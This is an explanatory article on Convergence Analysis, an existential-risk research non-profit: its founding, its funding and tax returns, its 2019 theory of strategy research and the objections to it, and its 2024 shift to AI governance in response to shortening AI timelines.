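# Convergence Analysis: its theory of change and its move from existential-risk strategy to AI governance

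## Convergence Analysis and how it developed

Convergence Analysis is a non-profit research organisation that studies how humanity can avoid catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain started it in 2017 as a research collaboration on threats to human survival in general. In March 2024 it relaunched as an institute for AI scenarios and AI governance, with a team of ten and a new theory of change, which is an account of how its research would do good.

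### Theories of change, and the risks at issue

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps by which its work should produce the outcome it wants. For a research group, the shortest version has four steps: the group does research, someone reads it, the reader makes a different decision, and the decision lowers a risk. Any of these steps can fail. The research may be wrong. The reader may have no power to act on it, or may have been about to make the same decision anyway. Even if the decision changes as the researchers hoped, it may not affect the risk.

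A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count the nets and, with more effort, the cases of malaria. A group that works on the survival of humanity has no comparable measure, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. It can observe only the early results of its work, such as papers, readers and the occasional decision. It has to argue that these results lead to a lower risk, and a written theory of change lets outsiders inspect that argument. A theory of change can also help an organisation manage its work. CDCS, a research centre at the University of Edinburgh, explains in *How we work* that its theory of change gives staff and advisers a shared language and a way to set priorities, and that it frames the centre's reporting.

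An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to rank existential risks very high because extinction would remove every later generation along with the present one. But people can worry about extinction without being longtermists, as Kristoffersson argued on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that people have reason to put existential risk first if they think the catastrophe could come soon enough, and that most people now alive have a direct stake in the next fifty years.

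Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Timelines are estimates of when transformative or human-level AI will arrive. Kristoffersson wrote in 2025 that in 2020 he might have allowed 20 to 30 years for a great technological transformation, and that he might now allow ten. AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, as well as the research on them.

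Convergence has had two theories of change. From 2017, its founders held that high-level research on how best to reduce existential risk, which they called strategy research, would make catastrophe less likely by helping people already working on these risks make better decisions. Since 2024, Convergence has held that its work will help governments and the public steer transformative AI away from catastrophe by mapping how AI might develop, working out specific policies in detail, and sharing both widely.

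### From collaboration to institute

In its March 2024 relaunch announcement, Convergence Analysis described the years from 2017 to 2021 as a collaboration between Kristoffersson and Shovelain, with a range of other contributors. They published some of their findings on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a related site with a strong interest in AI, and advised individuals and groups, including the investment firm Lionheart Ventures. The collaboration became an American charity in 2018, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Convergence Analysis*.

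Convergence says that from 2021 to 2023 it laid the foundation for a research institution and built a larger team, but it has said little more about this period. Its posts on LessWrong, listed under *Convergence Analysis (org)*, give some idea of the work. The 2022 posts deal with technical questions, such as how to update the goals of an AI system. Reports on the British government's AI taskforce and its AI Safety Summit followed in October and November 2023, and a long run of reviews of AI regulation began in March 2024. The policy work therefore began some months before the relaunch.

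Convergence's funding can be traced in more detail because American charities file public tax returns. The contributions in this table come from the 2024 return, which Siviq has republished. The grants come from Cause IQ and from Grantable's *Convergence Analysis*, a compilation of funders' filings.

| Year | Contributions received | Largest grant on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $173,645 | Founders Pledge, $84,000 |
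| 2021 | $809,396 | Founders Pledge, $233,000 |
| 2022 | $251,000 | Founders Pledge, $251,000 |
| 2023 | $336,000 | DAFgiving360, $250,000 |
| 2024 | $964,890 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $320,000 |

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, was the largest funder on record over the five years, at $701,000. Much of that money was not for Convergence's core research. The 2022 grant, which equals all of that year's contributions, was for two named projects, one of them a study of cooperation between AI developers called Modeling Cooperation. The 2023 grant, $86,000, was for a project on technologies for pandemic defence. That grant and $250,000 from DAFgiving360, which manages accounts that let donors give anonymously, add up to exactly the year's contributions. DAFgiving360's accounting year ran to June 2024, so the date of its grant is inferred from that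 match. It seems that Convergence built its larger team mostly on what it had saved from 2021 and on one donor whose name is not public.

Convergence probably acted as fiscal sponsor to the cooperation and pandemic projects, receiving and managing money for work that had no charity of its own. Its 2024 return records $55,258 in "sponsee fees", exactly what it spent on the two projects together. If so, its spending on them is weaker evidence of its own priorities. According to Impala's *CONVERGENCE ANALYSIS*, which draws on the 2023 tax return, Convergence spent $284,500 on existential-risk strategy, $113,600 on modelling cooperation and $86,400 on pandemic defence that year. The two projects' share of programme spending thus fell from about two fifths in 2023 to about 7% in 2024.

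The March 2024 announcement presented ten academics and professionals with backgrounds ranging from technical AI alignment and hardware to ethics and mathematics. It attributed the new start to shorter timelines and society's need for clarity, and introduced three programmes: scenario research, governance recommendations and AI awareness. Deric Cheng, a former software engineer, became Convergence's AI Governance Lead. His undated entry in The Org's staff directory, which is not a strong source, credits him with designing the core theory of change and managing the launch.

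Convergence's formal purpose did not change when its programmes did, so the relaunch required no new charitable purpose. Its 2024 return still gave its mission as improving the long-term prospects of human civilisation, without mentioning AI, and still listed its main programme as existential-risk strategy research. Its page on the donation site Every.org, *Convergence Analysis*, combines material from both periods, with a slogan about transformative AI above a description of strategy research on nuclear technology, bioengineering and AI. None of this shows that the founders held on to the earlier theory, because legal purposes are often broad and web pages are often old.

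### Staff, budget and funders

Convergence Analysis published a review of its first full year as an institute in March 2025. It reported nine staff in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Portugal. It also wrote that it had begun 2024 with eight, which does not match the ten it had announced in March 2024; perhaps the announcement counted collaborators as well as staff. Harry Day, the first chief operating officer, was the only person to leave during the year. Michael Keough took over operations, and Gwyn Glasser joined as a researcher.

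Convergence's budget for 2024 was $950,000, of which $768,000 was for salaries and associated costs and $77,000 was for Threshold 2030, a conference on the economic effects of AI held in Boston that October. The rest covered travel, offices, publicity for a book and smaller items. The tax return reports $978,010 in expenses for the year, close to the budgeted amount. It lists no employees or salaries, but it does list $661,173 in "team fees" and research spending in twelve countries outside the United States, with by far the most in the United Kingdom, so Convergence evidently engages its researchers as contractors.

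Convergence reported raising about $800,000. The largest funder it named was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants on risks from advanced technology, which gave $280,000 from a programme on the concentration of power and $77,000 for the conference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, gave $87,000, and individual donors gave $50,000. The remaining $300,000 or so came from unnamed earlier funders who were honouring commitments. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund appears in Grantable's list, probably because grants in this field often pass through intermediaries. For example, the Foresight Institute gave Convergence $77,116 in 2024, almost exactly the sum that the Future of Life Institute had put towards the conference. Contributions on the tax return are about $165,000 higher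 than in the review. Money for sponsored projects may explain part of that gap, though Convergence has not published a reconciliation.

Convergence planned to spend $875,000 in 2025 and expected its funds to run out in June. At that rate, the $422,437 in cash it held at the end of 2024 would have lasted a little under six months. The $200,000 it raised in January and February should have added some weeks, though some of the year-end cash may have belonged to sponsored projects. Convergence asked donors for $440,000 to reach the end of the year and another $440,000 for a six-month reserve, which together would have kept its nine staff at work into July 2026. It also estimated the cost of two growth plans, at $1.85 million for five more people and $4.15 million for eleven more.

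### After March 2025

The year had begun busily. In January and February 2025 Convergence launched *Building a God*, a general-audience book on AI by its senior researcher Christopher DiCarlo, and published four reports, on the race to build superintelligence, an international AI agency, the Boston conference and short timelines. A book tour was to begin in May. But the newest item in LessWrong's list, which was still accessible in May 2026, dates from 10 April 2025. It is an essay by Cheng that opened a project called the AGI Social Contract, on how societies might share income and security once AI can do most human work. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level across the board.)

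That essay is the last dated activity found under Convergence's name, and it is not known whether the organisation was still working in late 2026. A list on LessWrong includes only what someone has posted and labelled there, so Convergence may have gone on publishing elsewhere. But thirteen of its posts appeared on the site between January and April 2024, so a year without any, straight after a warning about money, suggests that it may have stopped work. No published account gives the result of the appeal to donors.

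The charity still existed legally in June 2026, when Impala listed it as tax-exempt, with 2024 as the latest year of accounts. The listing is weak evidence that it was active, because the IRS automatically revokes the exemption only after three years in a row without a return. Kristoffersson's forum profile still read "CEO of Convergence" in June 2026, but the line is undated and may be outdated. The 2024 return listed both founders as chief executive and Shovelain also as president.

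Several researchers have moved on. Cheng now describes himself as Convergence's former AI Governance Lead and as Director of Research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that wants everyone to share in the economic benefits of advanced AI. His biography beside a December 2025 article in AI Frontiers lists the same post. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote Convergence's 2024 investigation of AI timelines, spent about a year on that subject before she joined 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, according to her *(Big reveal) Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast!* (2026). Cheng's *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* (2025) lists Justin Bullock, a senior researcher at the relaunch and an editor of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, as a contributor with the affiliation "ARI". Convergence reported only Day's departure for 2024, so Bullock either left in early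 2025 or had not counted as staff.

Cheng's move matters most, because a project seems to have gone with him. In March 2025 Convergence called the AGI Social Contract its largest current initiative. Cheng's research on jobs that resist automation, published that month, still linked to Convergence's website, but the essay that opened the project in April linked to a separate newsletter. He now describes the AGI Social Contract as a consortium of experts that he leads, and mentions Convergence only as a former employer.

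## The first theory: research to guide people who reduce existential risk

Most of Convergence's first theory of change appears in *A case for strategy research* (2019), which Siebe Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Rozendal, a temporary research assistant at Convergence, wrote the text, Shovelain provided many of the ideas, and Kristoffersson did much of the editing. They did not present the paper as a theory of change, but they said it gave some of the motivation for founding Convergence.

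Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The authors thought that the people in it who worked on existential risk had more or less settled on their goal but had little idea how to reach it. They called this strategic uncertainty, meaning that nobody knew which actions were valuable, insignificant or harmful. They quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* that for many key factors people do not even know whether more would help or hurt.

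Rozendal and his co-authors also listed what a field with strategic clarity would know: who the relevant actors are, what actions are available, how the future might develop from them, which sequences of actions make good plans, how to rank the plans, and that nothing important is missing. They judged that people working on existential risk had only a basic understanding of each. Probably no field meets the last standard, and a reader on LessWrong asked whether they had found any that did. If some strategic uncertainty always remains, we can't decide how much strategy research to do just from the fact that it exists.

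### From values to action

The theory divides the work of doing good into levels, and the results of each guide the next. Values research, which is roughly ethics, deals with what is worth caring about. Someone who concludes that the long-term future matters most might adopt the goal of minimising existential risk. Strategy research takes that goal as given and looks for the best way to achieve it, for example by working out how to divide money and people among the risks according to how large each is and how soon it may arrive. The resulting plan is made up of smaller goals, which might include easing the competition around human-level AI. Tactics research looks for a way to achieve one of these smaller goals, for example by studying how to foster trust and cooperation on AI between the American and Chinese governments. Implementation follows, which in this case might mean arranging talks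 between officials.

Answers to higher-level questions are useful to more people but give each of them less guidance on what to do. For example, a finding that competition over AI is dangerous is relevant to diplomacy, company policy and technical safety work, but it doesn't give anyone in those fields a specific task. Rozendal and colleagues accepted this drawback because they thought skipping strategy was worse. People who skip it still act on some view of how the world works, but they don't examine that view. One example they gave was the view that when something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it. In a new field, such views are often wrong because nobody has thought about them for long or received feedback on them.

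Two kinds of research support all the levels. Informing research finds out what the world is like; in the American and Chinese case, it might cover what officials in each country believe about AI. Improvement research makes other research better by refining its methods or borrowing models from fields such as economics and computer science. Under this theory, facts are of limited use without a strategy to fit them into. For example, someone who learns of an improved method of gene writing but has no view of how biotechnology affects existential risk does not know whether to act on it.

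In a footnote, the authors preferred a broad definition of strategy research that includes informing and improvement research when they serve strategy. This definition is realistic, since nobody can plan without facts. But it makes the theory harder to test, because much existing research on AI or pandemics would count as a success for it.

### The S-curve model

People are uncertain about ethics and tactics too, so the authors needed a way to compare the levels. They proposed that the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as work accumulates. The slope of each curve is the value that a little more research would add, which is what matters to someone deciding where to put the next dollar or month of work.

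In the early phase, two things slow progress at a level. The first is confusion at the level above. For example, people who are unsure of their values will probably pick strategic questions that turn out not to matter to them. The second is that the field has vague concepts and no agreement on which questions are central. Researchers have to sort this out, in work the paper calls disentanglement, and progress on ethics does not help with it. In the middle phase, answers from above have ruled out many irrelevant questions, and each good piece of research raises several new questions worth pursuing. The paper predicted exponential growth in this phase. By the late phase, researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, depend on information that nobody has yet, or belong to the level below. By then, the level below has got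 through its own slow start, and the next dollar achieves more there.

From this they drew the rule of thumb to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". This meant starting at the top and moving down past any level where further research would hardly change the conclusions. They thought the goal of reducing existential risk was unlikely to change much, so they ruled out values research as the main priority and moved to the next level, strategy. They did not want everyone to work on strategy. They thought moral philosophers might do best to continue with moral philosophy, and that some money should go to tactics and even implementation, partly to build skills the field would need later.

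The model is a sketch, without data or equations, and it does not quite support the paper's conclusion that more strategy research would be highly valuable because the field was immature. On the paper's own curve, progress is slow and the slope is shallow when a field is immature. Strategy research is the better choice only if the field was already reaching the steep part, or if a donor also counts the benefit of reaching it sooner. The second reading is more charitable, and it treats strategy research as an investment whose returns arrive years later, if they arrive at all. A critic could also accept the whole model and think that strategy research on existential risk was already in its late phase.

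### The case for holding back from direct action

People learn a lot by trying things, so Rozendal and colleagues had to explain why those working to reduce existential risk should wait. They granted that it is hard to tell how receptive policymakers are without dealing with them, but worried that people who cannot tell helpful actions from harmful ones may do lasting damage. Approaching the wrong policymakers, or the right ones badly, could make governments less likely to take existential risk seriously. They thought strategy research was safer because its general recommendations are less likely to be wrong and are further from implementation, which leaves more chances to catch a mistake. Strategy researchers can also change course, and may even conclude that the field needs less strategy research.

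Max Daniel, the paper's most thorough critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to part of this argument. He pointed out that some contact with government is both safe and informative, since a person can interview officials, study past cases or take a government job without recommending anything. Rozendal agreed, and said that the paper should have used "affecting" or "changing" instead of "interacting". With that correction, the argument only warns against making big changes without enough understanding, which few people would dispute.

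It leaves much room for action. A commenter on Carrick Flynn's essay *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* argued that people can learn from early mistakes as long as they can reverse them, and that whoever reaches policymakers first can present AI as a safety issue before others present it as a military advantage. Rozendal and his co-authors came close to this view in a footnote, where they favoured AI policy work on near-term and medium-term issues because it would still yield information at a much lower risk of long-term harm.

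Their claim that general advice does less harm is also open to doubt. General advice is less likely to be wrong partly because it is less specific. And if each level guides the one below, a mistake in strategy misdirects all the tactics and actions that follow from it, and may be harder to notice than a meeting that goes badly. The researchers recognized some of this danger, warning that poor strategy research could confuse important people and that exaggerating the uncertainty could hold back careful actors while careless ones took the lead. They also accepted that it could sometimes be right to act before the strategy was clear, such as when a catastrophe may be near.

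### The intended users

The paper ends with advice to four groups. Researchers should consider how their work fits into the larger picture and write up the assumptions that guide them, even as rough blog posts, unless publication would be dangerous. Research organisations should encourage this. Donors should fund new strategy organisations and strategy work at existing ones, expecting many projects to fail and a few to matter a great deal. Effective altruists who want to enter the field could take an internship, publish a simple model of a strategic problem, or use their operations skills to support an organisation or start one.

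Governments and AI companies are not among the four. The paper treats governments mainly as bodies that other people might influence, for better or worse. In the American and Chinese example, Convergence might argue that competition over AI deserves priority. A donor would then have to agree and pay for a study of trust between the two governments, the researchers would have to find something workable, somebody would have to take it to officials, and the officials would have to act. Convergence would control only the first step. A small group without political contacts can still do good this way, by improving the choices of people who have contacts or money. But with so many steps, success is hard to see. Rozendal and his co-authors wrote that it is difficult to trace consequences back to a particular research project even after it has ended, and they thought it very likely that a number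 of projects were a waste of resources. As a partial remedy, they suggested that outsiders evaluate research organisations.

There was also some doubt about whether the research was reaching its intended readers. Wei Dai, who wrote about AI strategy on LessWrong, had heard that a fair amount of strategy discussion took place privately among people at places like OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and said the authors did not seem to be part of it. Rozendal confirmed that they were not as well connected. Dai also reported posting about AI strategy and getting few responses from professional strategists. Kristoffersson thought people at those institutions had little reason to use public forums because they could get quick feedback from colleagues. He favoured semi-independent teams that kept in touch but explored different questions, and he thought ten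 active people would be enough for a lively public discussion. That may be right, but the discussion would guide people at those institutions only if some of them read it.

### What Convergence did with the theory

The mission statement still on Convergence Analysis's Every.org page closely fits this theory. In it, Convergence described its core activity as building stronger theoretical foundations for existential risk reduction through interdisciplinary basic research. It called its approach technical and systematising, and drew on philosophy, mathematics, computer science and several social and cognitive sciences. It also said it would promote ways of reducing the risks, but didn't specify an audience.

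The clearest example of this systematising approach is *Crucial questions for longtermists* (Aird, 2020), by Michael Aird, who wrote for Convergence. It gathers the questions whose answers might cause a major shift in how longtermists spend their time and money. Attention and funding had grown quickly over the previous decade, and the relevant research was scattered across articles, books, blogs and podcasts that often used different terms for similar things. Aird meant the collection to be an aid to thought, a kind of research agenda and a structured reading list, with linked documents listing sources on each topic. He explicitly placed it on the strategy level of the 2019 scheme. It assumes longtermism, mostly sets ethics aside, and concentrates on questions that explain why longtermists choose different strategies, including some that they seemed to have overlooked.

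*Crucial questions for longtermists* has four parts: big-picture questions, emerging technologies, specific existential risks such as nuclear war and climate change, and general factors such as war and the quality of institutions. Aird divides the topics in each part into broad questions, then breaks those into narrower ones.

One topic is the timing of work and donations. A donor who wants to improve the long-term future can spend money now or invest it and spend more later. The choice depends partly on how people's leverage over the future will change, which depends on whether they will learn more about what to do, whether longtermist causes will become less neglected, when windows of opportunity will open and close, and whether people are biased towards thinking that their own time is unusually important. It also depends on how well a donor can pass resources on, given investment growth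 rates, the risk of expropriation, and whether the people who eventually control the money would use it in ways the donor endorses. Aird adds that some direct work may have compounding benefits, which would favour starting early, and that work crowded into one period may bring diminishing returns. A donor has reason to spend now if they expect an important window to open soon, and reason to wait if they expect to learn a lot and trust the future holders of the money. Aird does not choose between spending and waiting, but the breakdown would help donors who disagree find the belief on which they differ.

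The collection also shows how broad Convergence's interests still were, covering AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology, totalitarianism and recovery from the collapse of civilisation. AI governance, which was one of Convergence's main programmes four years later, gets a single question, about how important governance, strategy and policy work is and which types matter most.

One exchange under the post worked much as the theory intended. Aird had asked how small a population could be and still have enough genetic diversity to survive. A reader with a background in population biology replied that a small, scattered population, such as 10,000 people in about a hundred groups, would more likely die out from harsh conditions, random fluctuations, or the loss of knowledge and technology. Aird agreed, and explained that he had left out some of these factors because he knew little about the field. By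 publishing an unfinished framework, he got expert help that he might not have known to ask for. The exchange also showed that a generalist who maps so many fields can easily miss what specialists consider basic.

Convergence Analysis also gave advice directly, to Lionheart Ventures among others. According to a directory entry, *Lionheart Ventures Investors*, the firm invests in very young companies, especially in safe AI and mental health technologies, and aims to reduce risks to civilisation while earning a return. This route was much shorter than the one through donors and researchers, because an investor can act on the advice itself. Convergence has not said what it advised or whether Lionheart changed any investment as a result.

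### Objections and replies

Most of the known outside reaction to the early work comes from comments under the posts. The criticism was more detailed than the praise, but some of the reaction was warm. Daniel, usually wary of attempts to establish terminology, was happy to see the framework spelled out because public writing on related ideas was so vague.

Jan Kulveit, commenting on LessWrong, thought that public strategy work would probably do more harm than good, because good work would run into information hazards and bad work would create confusion. Rozendal called this a very strong claim and offered as counterexamples Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* and a paper on the unilateralist's curse, the danger that whichever member of a group is most optimistic about a risky action will take it alone. Kulveit answered that a private process can produce good public results, and doubted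 that any public discussion had led to Drexler's report. His reply was fair, since the examples show at most that finished work can be safe to publish, and the 2019 paper urged researchers to share provisional ideas as well. But the paper made an exception for hazardous ideas, and Rozendal mentioned a network in which people could share such drafts privately. Kristoffersson reasoned that if people could discuss *Superintelligence* in public, they could discuss the harmless parts of strategy too.

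David Manheim objected that people predict events too poorly in most areas of existential risk for strategy research in general to be worth much. Kristoffersson replied that better prediction itself required strategy research, and that Convergence was not recommending everything that looked like strategy research. His reply assumed that such research can improve prediction, which Manheim doubted. A better answer might have been that some strategic findings need little forecasting. Daniel's own example of a valuable finding was that existential risk from human activity is much higher than the risk from nature. Manheim then told Kristoffersson that he worried most about attention hazards, the danger of drawing people's attention to harmful possibilities, and declined to go into detail in public. Kristoffersson had already said that Convergence was prioritizing research on handling information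 hazards.

Daniel challenged the central idea of the theory. He was pessimistic about outside researchers sitting at their desks and considering in the abstract how to allocate resources among existential risks. He expected useful strategic work to look more like executives debating their company's plans than like Newton working out his mechanics, and he preferred concrete projects, such as collecting better data on AI research or interviewing American officials about their understanding of AI. Kristoffersson conceded that desk research on allocation could easily be a poor use of time, but was somewhat more hopeful about narrower questions that would inform it. Rozendal was about to start a summer internship at another research centre, studying almost exactly the question Daniel had dismissed, and hoped to convince him. He also argued that the best company strategies rest on substantial research,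 and that companies have a clear measure of success in profit, which groups working on existential risk lack. That last point supports Daniel at least as much, because without such a measure desk researchers have little way of knowing when they are wrong.

Daniel also thought that this kind of research had already found nearly all the important ideas it could. He believed that many more crucial considerations existed, but doubted that people could reliably discover them this way. He could name fewer valuable results from the previous five years than he would have expected, given the resources that the Future of Humanity Institute and others had put into strategy research. Others shared part of this view. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* lists as a common misconception the idea that brilliant people should spend their time looking for unknown crucial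 considerations, though its author also thought that the field badly needed strategic clarity.

Daniel told Kristoffersson that they were making different predictions, and that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson welcomed the challenge and hoped to meet it "sooner rather than later", but added that foundational research might need time to produce results. *Crucial questions for longtermists* appeared the following year. It carefully disentangles the questions, but it could not settle the disagreement with Daniel because Aird left most of the work of answering them, and even of gathering evidence on them, for later.

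## Why the organisation turned to AI governance

Convergence Analysis has said little in public about why it changed course. In one sentence of its March 2024 announcement, it said that timelines to advanced AI had shortened and that society urgently needed clarity about the paths ahead and the right courses of action. It added some narrower reasons when it introduced each programme. Neither founder seems to have published a fuller explanation, so much of what follows is inference from older papers, tax returns and scattered comments.

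### The stated reasons

Convergence thought too few people were studying how AI might develop. It saw possible futures ranging from prosperity without work to the collapse of society, and found a serious lack of research on how likely each was and what would cause it. It planned to start with scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in under 15 years. The announcement gave no other figure to indicate what Convergence meant by shorter timelines.

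It also thought that although people had publicly called for dozens of AI policies, for many of them nobody had worked out in detail whether the policy was feasible, how well it would work or what unwanted effects it might have. A policymaker or chief executive who wanted an informed view had to spend many weeks going through dozens of scattered sources. Convergence believed that people who did this ended up with different vocabularies and priorities, and then struggled to agree on what to do. The public was increasingly aware that AI could be dangerous but knew little about practical ways of governing it.

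Shorter timelines explain the urgency better than the choice of policy work, since they are a reason to do almost any work on AI faster, including technical research. The case for detailed policy reports also depends on a lack of analysis being one of the main obstacles to good policy, and Convergence did not give evidence that it was. Policies also fail because companies oppose them or legislators have other priorities, and a better report may not help much with either.

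### The 2019 conditions for acting sooner

In their 2019 paper, Rozendal and colleagues discussed three conditions that would weaken the case for strategy research and favour earlier action. The first was a shortage of time. Strategy research becomes useful only after researchers have built and refined their models, found the most important considerations, and passed the results to someone who can use them. The more likely something dangerous, such as human-level AI, is to arrive soon, the better it is to act on today's best guess. For a group like Convergence, that would mean spending less time on general questions and more on advice that officials could use straight away.

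The authors were reluctant to do this in 2019. They were very uncertain about timelines, especially for AI, and thought that acting as if timelines were short often had drawbacks or did harm in the long term, for example when people raised the alarm without nuance or tried to build a capable, reputable research field in a hurry. They added that many promising strategies take a long time to work, and thought these probably had high expected value even given the chance that time would run out.

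As a made-up example of this last argument, suppose a slow plan would do three times as much good as a quick one, but only if there is enough time for it, while the quick plan works either way. The slow plan is then the better choice if the chance of having enough time is above one in three. If the quick plan also does some harm, that threshold is lower still. On this reasoning, someone can believe that timelines have shortened and still prefer slow research, and should switch only when the chance of having enough time falls below the threshold.

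The second condition was that useful knowledge might already exist, with only a few people willing and able to act on it. Money would then do more good if spent on lobbying influential people or increasing the influence of people likely to make good decisions. The authors found it hard to judge whether this condition held. They noted that building influence and coalitions may take decades, which favours starting early, but that some strategy research also takes a long time.

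The third condition was that other people might be about to do something hard to reverse. The authors worried about governments adopting national AI policies too early or without enough nuance, because new rules from a major power could rule out good strategies later. People who saw this coming could try to persuade the decision-makers to hold back. If that failed, it might be worth stepping in to limit the damage, even if it would have been better for nobody to move early. Both responses require people who understand the policies, so this condition also shifts effort from strategy to policy work. The authors believed that some hard-to-reverse actions were already under way, but that only some people had good opportunities to do anything about them.

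Convergence did not mention the 2019 paper in its announcement, and the founders do not seem to have compared the two texts, so any match between them is an inference. The first condition fits best, because shorter timelines were Convergence's main stated reason. Kristoffersson's own estimates also shortened between 2020 and 2025, though he did not link this to the relaunch.

The second condition fits poorly. In 2024 Convergence thought that usable knowledge was still missing, and responded with more research and public education. Its tax returns for 2022 to 2024 report no lobbying, although the US legal definition of lobbying is narrow and excludes comments on rules proposed by government agencies.

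The third condition only partly fits. Governments had begun to regulate AI, so decisions that would be hard to undo were closer than in 2019. But Rozendal and his co-authors had mainly feared that governments would act too soon, whereas Convergence in 2024 was concerned that there were few regulations and many half-examined proposals. Its plan to study the side effects of each proposal still reflected some of the old caution. Kristoffersson showed similar caution in a forum comment, probably from 2025. He asked another user how they would answer the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause in AI development too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it mattered most.

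### A gradual change

Convergence narrowed its subject to AI before it made policy a main programme. Its description on LessWrong calls it an organisation "focused on AI strategy research". Elliot McKernon, who wrote several of Convergence's posts, last updated that description in May 2023. In the 2019 paper, "AI strategy" meant strategy research on existential risk from AI. Convergence was therefore presenting itself as a specialist in AI, but still as a strategy group, by May 2023 at the latest, ten months before the relaunch. Its posts on British AI policy followed in autumn 2023.

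Kristoffersson may have been interested in governance for longer. In an undated comment welcoming a new institute, he wrote that international long-term governance seemed "very high-leverage". The comment appears below the relaunch announcement in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest, so he probably wrote it before March 2024. In a comment higher up the list, he went further and ranked AI strategy and AI governance as the most valuable direct work on AI risk.

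He named the two together, and the 2019 paper had already treated them as overlapping. In a footnote, Rozendal and colleagues tentatively classed AI policy as a form of tactics research and AI governance as a combination of AI strategy and AI policy. On that classification, Convergence continued its strategy research when it turned to governance, but limited it to AI and added the more practical work of AI policy. The new scenario programme, which was to compare strategies across possible futures, would have counted as strategy research in 2019.

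The tax returns show when the money began to move. Siviq has republished the data from the original 2023 return, along with those for 2022 and 2024. They divide programme spending as follows:

| Programme | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk strategy research | $11,708 | $284,517 | $701,434 |
| Modelling cooperation between AI developers | $58,145 | $113,591 | $28,628 |
| Pandemic defence | $17,840 | $86,446 | $26,630 |

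Modelling cooperation and pandemic defence were outside projects. Convergence Analysis lists them among the teams it has fiscally sponsored in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, which confirms what the accounts suggested. Modeling Cooperation describes itself in *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance* as an independent group, formed in 2019 after its members took part in a training programme called AI Safety Camp.

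The remaining programme, existential-risk strategy, was Convergence's own. Spending on it rose about 24-fold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold in 2024, so the expansion began the year before the relaunch. The 2022 figure probably understates the founders' work, because the return lists Shovelain, Kristoffersson and Day at 40 hours a week each with no reported pay, and records $46,731 in management fees separately from the programmes.

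The returns give much less detail about what the strategy money paid for. All three describe the programme as producing insights on advanced technologies, "especially" AI, and spreading them to decision-makers and society. They also mention advice to organisations at the forefront of AI. The wording barely changes from year to year, and Convergence seems to have copied it without much thought, since every return from 2022 to 2024 reports that the cooperation project completed an early draft of the same paper. The growth in spending fits a gradual turn to AI governance, but the returns don't show how much of the 2023 money went to policy.

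### Other explanations

Convergence had the same two founders and the same board in all three returns, so new leadership is unlikely to explain its change of direction. New staff probably influenced the programmes more than the decision to have them. *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, one of the projects in the relaunch announcement, dates back to 2020, and Bullock seems to have brought it with him. DiCarlo was writing the book and hosting the podcast. But the founders had chosen these people. Kristoffersson wrote that he had tried to hire beyond the usual AI safety circles, but considered it very important that applicants took "short-ish AI timelines" seriously. The new staff therefore probably accepted the main reason for the relaunch before they arrived.

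Money may have mattered too. Convergence's funds without donor restrictions fell from $565,058 to $102,451 during 2023, according to Siviq's data. An organisation in that position needs new donors, and some may have found AI policy more attractive than general strategy research. Kristoffersson observed that grantmakers have a lot of influence even when they turn applicants down, because they shape incentives. But there is no direct evidence that funders influenced this decision, and the order of events counts slightly against it, because Convergence first spent much of its reserves on a larger team and the grants from the Future of Life Institute came in 2024.

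The evidence better supports the idea that Convergence responded to political interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the announcement, Convergence said there was wide consensus that AI needed more comprehensive and effective policies, and it gave the many unexamined proposals as a reason for its governance programme. This shows that it saw a need, but nothing published shows that policymakers had asked it for help before the relaunch. The government consultations it later reported were part of its work in 2024.

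Convergence seems to have moved from strategy to policy because it expected to run out of time. The move could also have been the next stage of its 2019 theory, in which Rozendal and colleagues expected the most valuable research to become more practical as a field matured, and promised more implementation "as we gain more clarity". But in 2024 Convergence was still writing of large uncertainties and an urgent need for clarity, which suggests that the field had not answered its strategic questions. Any clarity Convergence had gained by then was at most a secondary reason for the move.

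### "AGI is Near"

A year after the relaunch, Convergence had begun to doubt whether there was enough time for policy work either. In its March 2025 review, it wrote that AGI or transformative AI might well arrive within five years. It pointed to rapid progress since ChatGPT, especially in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and had shown some expert-level abilities in technical fields. Convergence warned that if AGI did come that soon, the usual methods of researchers, campaigners and think tanks might stop working.

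Convergence did not explain why, but the steps in its second theory show the problem. A policy report takes months to write. Officials then have to read it and draft a rule, legislators or agencies have to approve the rule, and companies need time to comply. If AI changes quickly meanwhile, the rule may deal with systems that nobody uses any more. Teaching the public enough to affect government policy is probably slower still.

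This is the first of the 2019 conditions, applied to policy research instead of strategy research. The second theory therefore works best when timelines are short enough that general strategy research would mature too late, but long enough for governments to act on detailed proposals. In March 2024 Convergence was looking at scenarios of up to 15 years, which could give governments enough time. Five years would give them much less, and some of the work that Convergence had just built its programmes around might not produce results in time.

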